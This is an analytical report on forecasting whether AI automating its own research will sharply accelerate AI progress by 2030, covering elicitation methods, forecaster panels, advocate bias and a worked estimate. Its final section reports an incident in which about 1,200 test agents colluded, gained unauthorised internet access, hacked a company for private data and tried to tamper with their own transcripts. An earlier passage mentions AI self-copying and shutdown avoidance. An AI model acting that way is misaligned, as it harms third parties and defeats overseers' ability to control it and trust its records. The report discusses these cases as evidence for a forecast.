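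The Sheffield framework also requires the group to agree. It suits uncertain quantities such as *r*, the returns to research effort. The facilitator gives everyone a summary of the evidence, and each expert privately states a plausible range, a median and the quartiles. The facilitator fits a probability curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group. The experts discuss the curves and agree on the one that a rational, impartial observer would draw after listening to them. The facilitator then points out what this curve implies, such as the probability that *r* is above 1, and the experts revise it until they accept the implications.

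Organisations use the framework mostly for quantities that nobody will measure soon, such as the long-term effects of a new drug, so there are few direct tests of its accuracy. The framework could also hide the most important disagreement about *r*. If half the experts think that a fixed stock of chips brings *r* down to about 0.5, and the other half think that *r* stays near 1.5, a single-peaked curve centred on 1 describes nobody's view. In that case the facilitator should ask separately about each possibility and about the probability that chips are the limit.

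### How to combine the answers

Suppose five forecasters give a claim 1, 5, 10, 30 and 80 percent. The mean is 25 percent and the median is 10. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. The odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80 percent is odds of 4. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives:

(0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.111 × 0.429 × 4)^(1/5) ≈ 0.159

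Odds of 0.159 correspond to a probability of 0.159 / 1.159, or 14 percent. The table shows how each method's result changes when one person's estimate becomes more extreme.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 80% | 25% | 10% | 14% |
| The lowest is 0.01% instead of 1% | 25% | 10% | 6% |
| The highest is 99% instead of 80% | 29% | 10% | 23% |

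The mean barely changes when one forecaster's answer moves from unlikely to almost impossible. The geometric mean of odds changes a lot, and a single answer of zero makes it zero whatever the others say. The median doesn't change in either case, which limits the influence of careless answers but also of well-informed outliers.

The mean makes sense if the analyst thinks one of the five is right but has no idea which, while the geometric mean of odds makes more sense if each has part of the evidence. On questions about world politics, Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that averaging the logarithms of the odds, then moving the result further from 50 percent, was more accurate than the plain mean. Moving the result helps when forecasters have different information, because the group then knows more than any of its members. Forecasters of AI progress mostly read the same few reports,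 so there is less reason to do it. When the methods give answers as far apart as 10 and 25 percent, the analyst should also publish the individual forecasts.

For a compound claim, it is also better to collect probabilities for the whole chain from each expert and multiply them before combining across experts. Suppose three experts give the capability step 90, 50 and 10 percent, and give everything after it 10, 50 and 90 percent. Multiplying each expert's own numbers gives 9, 25 and 9 percent, with a median of 9 and a mean of 14. Taking the median or mean of each step first gives 50 percent for both steps and a product of 25 percent, which is higher than the 9 percent implied by two of the three experts' answers.

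All of these methods give each person the same weight, whereas Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to people who do well on a test. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers about ten test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives three values that they think the answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. If the expert is calibrated, about 5 percent of the true answers should fall below the lowest value, about 45 percent between the lowest and middle values, and so on. The analyst scores how well the results fit that pattern and how narrow the expert's ranges were, then multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. Anyone with very poor calibration gets a weight of zero.

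Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this on 33 studies. They used most of the test questions to set the weights and held back the rest to score the result. The weighted combination scored better overall than the equally weighted one in 26 of the 33. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, and it was less well calibrated on the held-back questions.

In AI, it is hard to find test questions that resemble the real one. The obvious choice is to ask about near-term benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 developments about as well as those who expected it later. Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on those questions would therefore have done little to settle which group was right about the longer term.

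### A pilot on threefold acceleration

The study closest to the five-step claim is a 2025 pilot by METR and FRI. Its 18 participants were ten superforecasters and eight experts who had technical experience in AI or had forecast it. One expert had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three others had done research in machine learning.

They estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. METR defines the growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to increase the older model's computing power to match the newer model's performance, using the algorithms of the older model's time and about three months of adjustments. For example, if the newer model uses twice the computing power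 and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, the factor is four. An imagined panel of experts decides whether two models perform equally well by judging their economic value.

The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent. Both groups thought that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up, and that improvements made after a model's main training were the most likely to do so.

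These numbers don't apply directly to the five-step claim. The question leaves less time than a deadline at the end of 2030, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027. It also requires the fast pace to last twice as long, but it counts acceleration from any cause, including more chips. At the 13-fold yearly growth in effective compute calculated earlier, six years of growth would multiply effective compute almost five million times.

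The participants then answered the same question assuming that certain events had happened. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects, the median forecasts became 20.5 percent for the experts and 18 percent for the superforecasters, narrowing the gap between the groups from 12 points to 2.5. A better-than-human score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, would have given them little new information, because many already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the participating experts thought threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

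Conditional estimates can help show where people disagree. If two people's estimates move together once they assume the condition, they mostly disagreed about whether it would happen. A superforecaster who gives 8 percent overall and 18 percent given the month-long projects can't consistently put the chance of those projects above 44 percent (8/18), because a higher chance would push the overall estimate above 8 percent. An expert who goes from 20 to 20.5 percent either already thought the projects were almost certain or doesn't think they matter much. We can't tell which from the medians, and the overall and conditional medians may come from different people.

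In the pilot, METR and FRI also asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year. The experts' median estimates were above 18 percent for all four, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration in AI progress raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap. The experts generally took threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided about that, and doubted that AGI would change energy use so quickly. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about what fast AI progress would do to the world.

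The medians are unreliable because so few people took part. Even if the eight experts were a random sample, a 93 percent confidence interval for the median of all experts would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. They weren't a random sample, and METR warns that they don't represent AI experts in general. On several questions the participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and some of their written reasons suggest that they understood the terms differently. The pilot can't establish that the median among all experts is 20 percent, or that it is higher than the median among superforecasters. It provides better evidence that month-long research projects are worth measuring.

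### The feedback argument and AI researchers

Grace and colleagues presented AI researchers with the argument for an intelligence explosion and asked, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?" The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years.

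The median answer in 2023 was "about even chance". AI Impacts gives the shares of the 299 answers.

| Answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

A chart in the published paper pairs the percentages with the wrong answers, so "quite likely" appears beside 0–20 percent. If each answer is counted as the midpoint of its band, the mean is about 44 percent.

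The 44 percent figure can't be read as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the question assumes that AI systems already do nearly all the research and gives no date. The argument is also only that the loop *could* have this effect, so someone might accept it and still expect regulation or a shortage of chips to prevent it. Two related questions had lower median answers for the near term. Supposing that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years later, and an 80 percent chance after 30 years. The median chance that there would be AI vastly better than people at all professions was 10 percent after two years and 60 percent after 30.

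In the five-step chain, these answers bear on the steps after deployment. They suggest that in 2023 a typical AI researcher would have given those steps together a moderate probability. But a tenfold speed-up of all technology is a much greater change than a threefold speed-up of AI, and the answers are now three years old. Portfolio's account of the December 2024 round focuses on arrival dates and extreme risks, and doesn't make clear whether the survey repeated this question.

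Field and colleagues' interviews are more useful for understanding the reasons behind such answers. The team invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The team found participants through publications on the subject, conference workshops, personal contacts and other participants' recommendations.

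Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Sixteen nevertheless raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the difficulty was recognising the few good ideas among many bad ones. An analyst could improve the question for the capability step by asking when AI systems will choose between research directions as well as experienced researchers do.

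Many interview participants also expected companies to keep systems that can do AI research to themselves, mainly because releasing them would help competitors and computing power is scarce. The abstract gives the number as 17 of 25, but the results section gives it as half of the 20 people who addressed the question clearly. Keeping a system private would make outside confirmation less likely, but the company could still use it for research, so this expectation is no reason to lower the probability of the deployment step.

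Field and colleagues don't claim that their sample is representative. One author identified the themes alone, and an AI model sorted the transcripts into the categories for the charts, so the counts are approximate. People who agree to an hour's interview on this subject probably take it more seriously than those who decline, so the finding that 23 out of 25 didn't dismiss it is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

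### How well forecasters have done on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) devoted one round of its panel, in November and December 2025, to AI research and development. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that FRI designed the questions to bear on whether AI-driven improvements in AI could lead to an explosion of capabilities. The published highlights are mostly about inputs and side effects. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, and beginners to remain about 7 percent of new hires at big technology companies.

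In one question, experts forecast the best score an AI model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. A reader objected that the comparison exaggerates the progress. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best models at the time of the survey had each solved only one, but together they had solved three. The objection is fair, because such a small test is weak evidence of general ability. But the panel had to forecast the score of a single model, and its 2026 forecast was much too low.

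A later round shows the same tendency. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the best system's time horizon at the end of the year, at a success rate of 80 percent instead of 50. The best when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

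The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to the older, slower trend in METR's data. If the figure had kept doubling every three months, as it had since 2024, it would have passed ten hours by the end of the year. The panel seems to have expected a return to the slower trend, though there was little sign of one.

FRI also reported in 2025 that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. But superforecasters aren't always more cautious than experts. In the 2026 survey, their median date for a system that completes eight-hour tasks 80 percent of the time was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Researchers' forecasts haven't always moved to earlier dates, either. Of the 18 tasks in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the 2023 respondents gave later dates for 15.

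An analyst who uses these panels should probably raise the panels' near-term estimates of AI capabilities, and therefore the probability of the capability step. The panels' record gives much less reason to raise the probabilities of the returns and bottlenecks steps. Forecasters who underestimated programming scores for years could still be right that a chip shortage would slow automated research, because no benchmark has tested that so far.

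## Keeping opinions of advocates out of the estimate

Most people who argue publicly about recursive self-improvement have no forecasting record to check. Many work for AI companies, raise money to prevent AI disasters, or have built a reputation on doubting the technology. An analyst still has to read them because they produce most of the evidence, but the analyst's opinion of them can easily affect the estimate.

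People mix up three questions: whether the claim is true, whether its advocates reason well, and whether they deserve trust or money. Someone can be right for bad reasons, or reason well and still run an organisation that wastes donations.

### A claim and a charity

In March 2012 the blogger Alexander Kruel published *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. He was assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity co-founded by Yudkowsky that worked on making future AI systems safe, or "friendly". Kruel listed nine premises:

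1. Fast, and therefore dangerous, self-improvement is logically possible.
2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible.
4. It is the default result of creating AGI.
5. People will develop AGI quickly.
6. The Institute can solve the problem of making AI friendly.
7. The Institute does not increase the risks from AI.
8. It does not make the future worse in other ways.
9. It makes sense to support the Institute now.

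Kruel treated the probability of an explosion as the probability that premises 1 to 5 are all true. He then assumed all five and treated the probability that the Institute was a worthwhile charity as the probability that premises 6 to 9 are all true. He gave no numbers. Although these calculations are separate, he concluded from both together that the Institute was probably a bad choice, partly because an explosion requires so many things to be true. One commenter suggested putting the two calculations in separate documents.

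A forecaster should ignore premises 6 to 9, because the Institute's competence has no effect on how quickly AI software improves. Kruel also wrote danger into the earlier premises, but the five-step claim would be true even if the acceleration harmed nobody.

People who replied also found errors in the logic. The pseudonymous writer gwern objected that some premises already imply others, so Kruel was counting the same doubts twice. Anything economically feasible, for example, must also be physically and logically possible. If someone gives premises 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 90, 80 and 50 percent, the probability that all three are true is 50 percent, but multiplying gives 36 percent. Kruel conceded the point. Gwern also made Yudkowsky's point about adding stages, noting that if no premise may exceed 99 percent, dividing each of two premises into three lowers the highest possible answer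 from 98 percent to 94 percent.

Another commenter noted that an explosion could happen without being the default result of AGI, or could happen a thousand years from now. They also pointed out that premise 9 is the conclusion Kruel was trying to assess.

Kruel's argument about money is better. Suppose AI has a 60 percent chance of wiping out humanity and some other danger has a 10 percent chance. If work on AI were only a sixth as likely to succeed as work on the other danger, a donor would do no better by funding the AI work. So a donor needs more than the claim's probability to decide where to give, and finding that a charity is ineffective is no reason to lower that probability.

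GiveWell, which evaluates charities, judged the Singularity Institute separately from the subject of AI. Its blog took the risks and benefits of AI seriously and regretted that many people laugh at the subject, but GiveWell did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky wrote that the Institute's explicit recognition of problems he had raised was a significant mark in its favour. That is a good reason to think better of an organisation, but it isn't evidence for or against an intelligence explosion. *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, the Institute's answer, also separates the importance of AI risk from the Institute's efficiency at reducing it, so a reader can accept one and reject the other.

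### Deference and dismissal

Much of the discussion under Kruel's post was about the people involved. Yvain, a LessWrong writer, asked whether Kruel had read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of several hundred essays on reasoning. Kruel thought he had read about 30. Yvain considered it unfair to demand that an atheist read every theologian before arguing, but fair for a neurosurgeon to dismiss someone who has read nothing about neurosurgery. He wasn't sure which case Kruel's resembled.

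Kruel then asked which essays had changed Yvain's mind about AI. Yvain looked through the list and was surprised to find none that seemed likely to have done so directly. He candidly suggested that he might have deferred to the writer after realising that the writer was very smart and believed the claim. Kruel replied by appealing to different authorities, listing intelligent people who had read the essays and disagreed, including Robin Hanson and Katja Grace.

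Kruel also quoted emails from people he considered more knowledgeable than himself. One of these people described believers as bright adults who had never outgrown their "science-fiction addiction". Rejecting a belief because of how someone came to hold it is the genetic fallacy. A love of science fiction may explain why someone became interested in intelligence explosions, but it doesn't affect the returns to research. Kruel's opponents also attacked him personally, and one called him a troll.

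Bad arguments are easy to mistake for evidence against their conclusion. Kruel's double-counting removes one reason for thinking an explosion unlikely, but it doesn't make an explosion more likely. Nor does a bad argument for an explosion make one less likely, beyond a small effect that arises because true claims tend to have better arguments available. If a given advocate has a 50 percent chance of arguing badly for a true claim and a 60 percent chance for a false one, a bad argument should lower an estimate of 20 percent to about 17 percent.

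An advocate's record can affect how much weight to give their unexplained opinions. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that great confidence in a fast take-off (a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it) was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, because the arguments for it had significant gaps and its supporters had not yet addressed many possible objections. If that is right, it is a reason to rely less on Yudkowsky's intuitions about AI, but not a reason to expect a slow take-off.

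### When the argument is enough

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Yudkowsky illustrates his own rule for handling authority with two people who each make a surprising statement about rocks. Barry is a famous geologist, and Charles is a fourteen-year-old delinquent. If neither gives reasons, it makes sense to believe Barry and doubt Charles. But if both then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, Barry's reputation should count for very little.

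The reasoning is about causes. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and experts tend to believe it because they have seen that evidence. An expert's belief is a sign that the evidence exists. Someone who has examined the evidence directly no longer needs the sign:

P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. When the sprinkler is on, the pavement has a 90 percent chance of being slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore estimate a 9 percent chance of slippery pavement. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should estimate 90 percent, and learning that it is also night doesn't change that estimate, because knowing about the sprinkler "screens off" the time of day.

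The equation holds only if the analyst understands the argument and has seen all of it. Yudkowsky admitted that a real expert is more likely to know about counterevidence, and may judge a step by intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. Hanson objected in the comments that people seldom present full technical cases, and that their stated arguments are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people usually give authority too much credit when they could partly assess the arguments themselves. He made an exception for global warming, where so many observations matter that someone who tries to check them all will do worse than someone who decides whom to trust.

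An analyst can check the growth equation for recursive self-improvement line by line, so it doesn't matter whether its author works for Anthropic or dislikes the company. The source does matter for the number of people AI systems have replaced inside Anthropic, because outsiders can't check that number.

A later commenter on Yudkowsky's essay warned that popular cranks explain themselves well, while experts often do so badly and overlook replies they could have made. Since one hidden flaw can ruin an argument, someone who can follow only half of it may do better to rely on authority. An analyst who can't say which step a competent critic would attack probably hasn't understood the argument well enough to ignore who wrote it.

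### How much a statement should count

When a speaker's authority still matters, an analyst can treat their statement like any other evidence. Its strength is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim were false. Multiplying the claim's prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

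Suppose an analyst gives a claim 20 percent, which is odds of 0.25. An advocate would publicly support the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. The advocate supports it:

0.25 × (0.9 / 0.6) = 0.375

Odds of 0.375 correspond to a probability of 27 percent. The change is small because the advocate would probably have spoken up anyway. Silence would have been more informative, since its likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.4 would lower the estimate from 20 percent to 6 percent.

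If the advocate would say the same thing with probability 0.9 whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 20 percent. An advocate's bias can therefore make their support uninformative, but their support should lower the estimate only if they are more likely to support false claims than true ones.

Three such statements, treated as independent, would raise the estimate to 46 percent:

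0.25 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 0.84

But suppose two of the advocates mostly repeat the one who spoke first. Each might then endorse the claim with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.90 if it is false. Each of their statements would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06, and the estimate would reach 29 percent instead of 46.

Publications on recursive self-improvement often share authors and sources. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote Forethought's report on the software intelligence explosion, and both co-wrote the 22-author paper by Chan and colleagues. Jack Clark is another co-author of that paper, and Cunningham and colleagues cite his 60 percent forecast as evidence. Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill for the returns to research. These works offer several useful arguments to check, but fewer independent opinions than titles. The 22 co-authors also don't provide 22 independent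 opinions, because they signed one text and could all read the same evidence.

Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. A company reluctant to admit something embarrassing might do so with probability 0.4 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the admission would raise an estimate of 20 percent to 67 percent. The company is less likely to speak than the enthusiastic advocate, but its statement is much more informative.

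Analysts have to adjust all of these ratios for what they already know. An analyst who raises the estimate because of Davidson's argument, and raises it again because Davidson believes the argument, counts one piece of evidence twice.

### What the companies report

Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their newest AI systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research before outsiders noticed. Existing reporting rules either don't properly cover this use or don't specify what companies must report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but the coverage is "incomplete and uneven". These gaps limit how far an outside analyst can avoid relying on testimony.

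The most relevant figure is Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that AI systems lead, which rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic says it used its own models to make the ratings, which may therefore overstate how much of the work AI did.

But a constant error can't explain the rise. Suppose the models wrongly credit AI with a fifth of the work that people led. The index would have been about 20 percent in March even if AI had led nothing. It was 1 percent, so the models can't have been making an error that large from the beginning. The measured rise could still be too large if later ratings were more generous, or if employees began to describe their work differently. Anthropic could test this by having outsiders rate a random sample of the same projects without knowing which month each came from.

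Even an accurate index would measure the share of work rather than the share of progress. The 26 percent might be mostly routine experiments, while people still make the few decisions that matter most. The rise is good evidence that Anthropic is handing research over to AI systems, which is relevant to the deployment step, but weaker evidence that these systems can soon do all of it.

An analyst can compare statements by asking what each speaker stands to gain.

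| Statement | What the speaker might gain | Does it run against that interest? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic reports that AI led 26 percent of its research. | Customers, investors and recruits | Mostly no, though it may also attract regulators |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's own research debugging tasks. | A reputation for honesty | Mostly yes, because it makes the product look weaker |
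| Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic join a call for governments to consider mandatory reporting. | Influence over the rules, and attention for powerful products | Partly, because reporting would cost their employers money and secrecy |
| Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus doubt that language models alone will lead to human-level AI. | Support for LeCun's rival approach, and for Marcus's reputation as a critic | No |

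The failed debugging tasks are the most credible evidence, and they count modestly against the view that AI can already do nearly all research. The doubts of LeCun and Marcus are weak evidence in themselves, since both have held similar views for years. Their arguments may still be good, and an analyst should judge them on their merits.

Advocates' interests aren't always obvious. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* leaves it to the company to decide whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. A finding that it hasn't would make Anthropic's models seem less impressive, but would also keep the company below a threshold for stronger precautions, so it isn't clearly a statement against interest. Warnings are ambiguous too. When an executive such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei warns that AI could soon become dangerously powerful, he invites restrictions on his company and also advertises its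 products.

### Habits that help

An analyst can write down a probability for each step before reading what advocates say, and keep a record of it. An analyst who later revises the estimate should be able to name the argument or observation that prompted the change. The IDEA protocol also begins with private estimates, but the result supporting the protocol concerns the discussion that follows, not the use of private estimates.

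Removing the names also helps, at least with arguments. A colleague can copy an argument into a plain list of premises before the analyst reads it. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts premises into four kinds, which also suit claims about self-improvement:

- **Definitional:** an acceleration means at least a tripling of the pace.
- **Factual:** AI systems led 26 percent of Anthropic's research in August.
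- **Causal:** more automated researchers would speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips.
- **Moral:** companies ought to slow down.

Moral premises don't belong in a probability estimate. The source of the factual premise has to be named, because its credibility depends on who did the measuring. For the other premises, an analyst can imagine that the argument came from someone on the opposite side. If the analyst gives a causal premise a different probability when it is attributed to LeCun instead of Clark, the analyst is judging the person.

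Writing the best case for each side, in words its supporters would accept, also helps an analyst give each view a fair probability, which they can't do if they know only its weakest version. Kruel's post opens with advice to repair an opponent's argument before answering it, but one critic complained that he had ignored the best opposing arguments, particularly Chalmers's.

Analysts have stakes of their own, so they should disclose their employer, their investments and any public predictions they would be embarrassed to abandon. Disclosure lets readers check more carefully the steps where a bias would matter, though it doesn't remove the bias.

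### An adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test or investigate a question together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term, according to *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*. The most relevant example is the Forecasting Research Institute's "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues summarise in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*.

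In April and May 2023, 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Everyone in the concerned group was a domain expert, while the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic took part for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

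They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. A good crux had to have an answer by 2030 and be likely to change at least one group's forecast for 2100.

The forecasts hardly converged. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the project's arguments. For example, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

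One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5 percent.

The answer to a question can change a person's estimate a good deal and still leave most of their uncertainty in place. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent. That estimate would fall to 6.2 percent if an event with a 20 percent chance happened, and rise to 29.7 percent if it didn't. Learning whether the event happened would still be only about 5 to 10 percent as informative as learning whether AI causes a catastrophe.

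Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so they hadn't simply misunderstood each other. Writing the best case for the other side seems to improve understanding without necessarily changing anyone's estimate. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on such arguments, and noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

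The study was about catastrophe, not recursive self-improvement, but two of its results are useful here. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically important fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. A collaboration on self-improvement should therefore spend most of its time on what happens after AI systems become capable. It should still spend some time on the capability step, because people who agree about 2100 may disagree about 2029.

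For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect their peers to change their minds only in response to surprising new information. That is reasonable, but if a few respected people change their minds and their colleagues follow, an observer may count dozens of changed opinions that all come from one piece of evidence.

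Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't convert many people either. In a survey of scholars who had taken part in one, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34 percent reported a change in beliefs, 24 percent reported none, and for about 41 percent the answer was complicated. Some said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. An analyst should use the method to find which step people disagree about, and shouldn't treat a failure to agree as a sign of stubbornness on either side.

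Past accuracy is also not enough to decide whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts from the larger tournament that preceded this project, using 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts did equally well overall.

### Who becomes an expert

The collaboration found its concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible and often worry about AI. This was a sensible way to find people who disagree with sceptics, but it means we can't use the group's median to estimate what experts in general think.

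The field as a whole has a similar problem, because people choose what to study. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 AI researchers think an intelligence explosion is likely and 800 don't. If 10 percent of the believers and 1 percent of the doubters specialise in the subject, the specialists will include 20 believers and 8 doubters. A survey would find that 71 percent of specialists expect an explosion, compared with 20 percent of all researchers, even if none of them had learned anything from specialising.

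Selection also affects who works at AI companies. People who think language models will soon stop improving have less reason to join a company that builds them, and those who consider the work too dangerous may refuse. This could partly explain why researchers at leading companies see a clear path to automating AI research more often than academics do, though another possible reason is that the companies' researchers see newer systems. Published critics are an unusual group as well, because people who find the whole idea silly rarely put in the time to refute it.

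None of this justifies ignoring specialists. Cardiologists also chose their field, and we don't usually discount their opinions for that. But cardiologists can correct their mistakes by seeing what happens to their patients, and specialists in intelligence explosions can't do the same because they have never observed one.

To judge how much selection matters, an analyst can ask specialists what they believed before they entered the field and what changed their minds. Those whose research changed their view provide better evidence than those who arrived with their present view. The analyst can also look at outsiders who were paid to study the subject. The sceptics in the collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on AI risk and barely changed their views, so familiarity with the arguments doesn't by itself produce concern. But the organisers had picked them because they disagreed strongly with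 the concerned group, so they weren't neutral either.

Knowing a subject well is also different from being good at estimating probabilities. Molly observes that farmers understand agriculture much better than traders do but don't seem to be better at trading crop futures. An analyst can ask specialists mainly for facts and mechanisms, such as how often an algorithm that works in a small experiment fails in a large one. Forecasters who didn't choose the subject can then use those answers to estimate the probabilities.

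## A complete estimate, and how to revise and score it

The claim from the five-step chain is that, by 31 December 2030, AI systems improving their own software will have brought three years' worth of AI progress within twelve months, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. The table gives each step a central value, and low and high values that an informed person could defend. All the values are illustrative. Some draw on the evidence in earlier sections, and others are closer to guesses. A reader who disagrees with one can replace it and multiply again.

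| Step, given the earlier ones | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Deployment | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Returns | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Bottlenecks | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Duration | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| **All five** | **2%** | **9%** | **32%** |

The 0.5 for capability comes from multiplying the odds of the 2 percent base rate by 50 to account for the growth in time horizons. Deployment gets 0.75 because competition gives developers strong reasons to automate their research, but a serious incident or a new law could stop them. The 0.6 for returns is the average probability that *r* is above 1.2 under the three lognormal curves fitted to Ho and Whitfill's intervals. The 0.5 for bottlenecks is used because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Duration gets 0.8 because a pace that has already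 tripled despite limited chips and data will probably last a while longer, though it could be a brief spurt.

The threshold for returns is 1.2 instead of 1 because, as calculated earlier, the claim requires software to improve five to seven times as fast as usual. With a threshold of 1, the average would be 74 percent.

The claim could also come true because people and AI systems together improve software fast enough. Suppose that happens in 5 percent of the futures where the main route fails:

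0.09 + 0.05 × 0.91 ≈ 0.14

Almost all of these extra futures come from the 62 in 100 where AI can't do nearly all the research or developers don't let it. In the others, a mixture of people and AI would probably fail for the same reasons as full automation. The total of 14 percent covers software only, so the broader claim, which also counts better chips and revenue, must be at least that probable.

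### Whether developers would hand over the research

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it would give them a major competitive edge and because they have unmatched data on their own workflows. Some staff at leading companies already delegate all of their coding to AI. Chan and colleagues report that AI generates half of the new code at Google, and that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away".

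Rivalry between countries pushes in the same direction. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. A government that takes this seriously has a reason not to slow its own companies unless it can check that other countries are slowing theirs. The tools for checking still need work.

The strongest evidence on the other side is an incident at OpenAI. The company gave roughly 1,200 of its AI agents cybersecurity tests to do in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorised internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. Failing to contain its agents during a test gives a developer good reason to hesitate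 before handing its research over to them.

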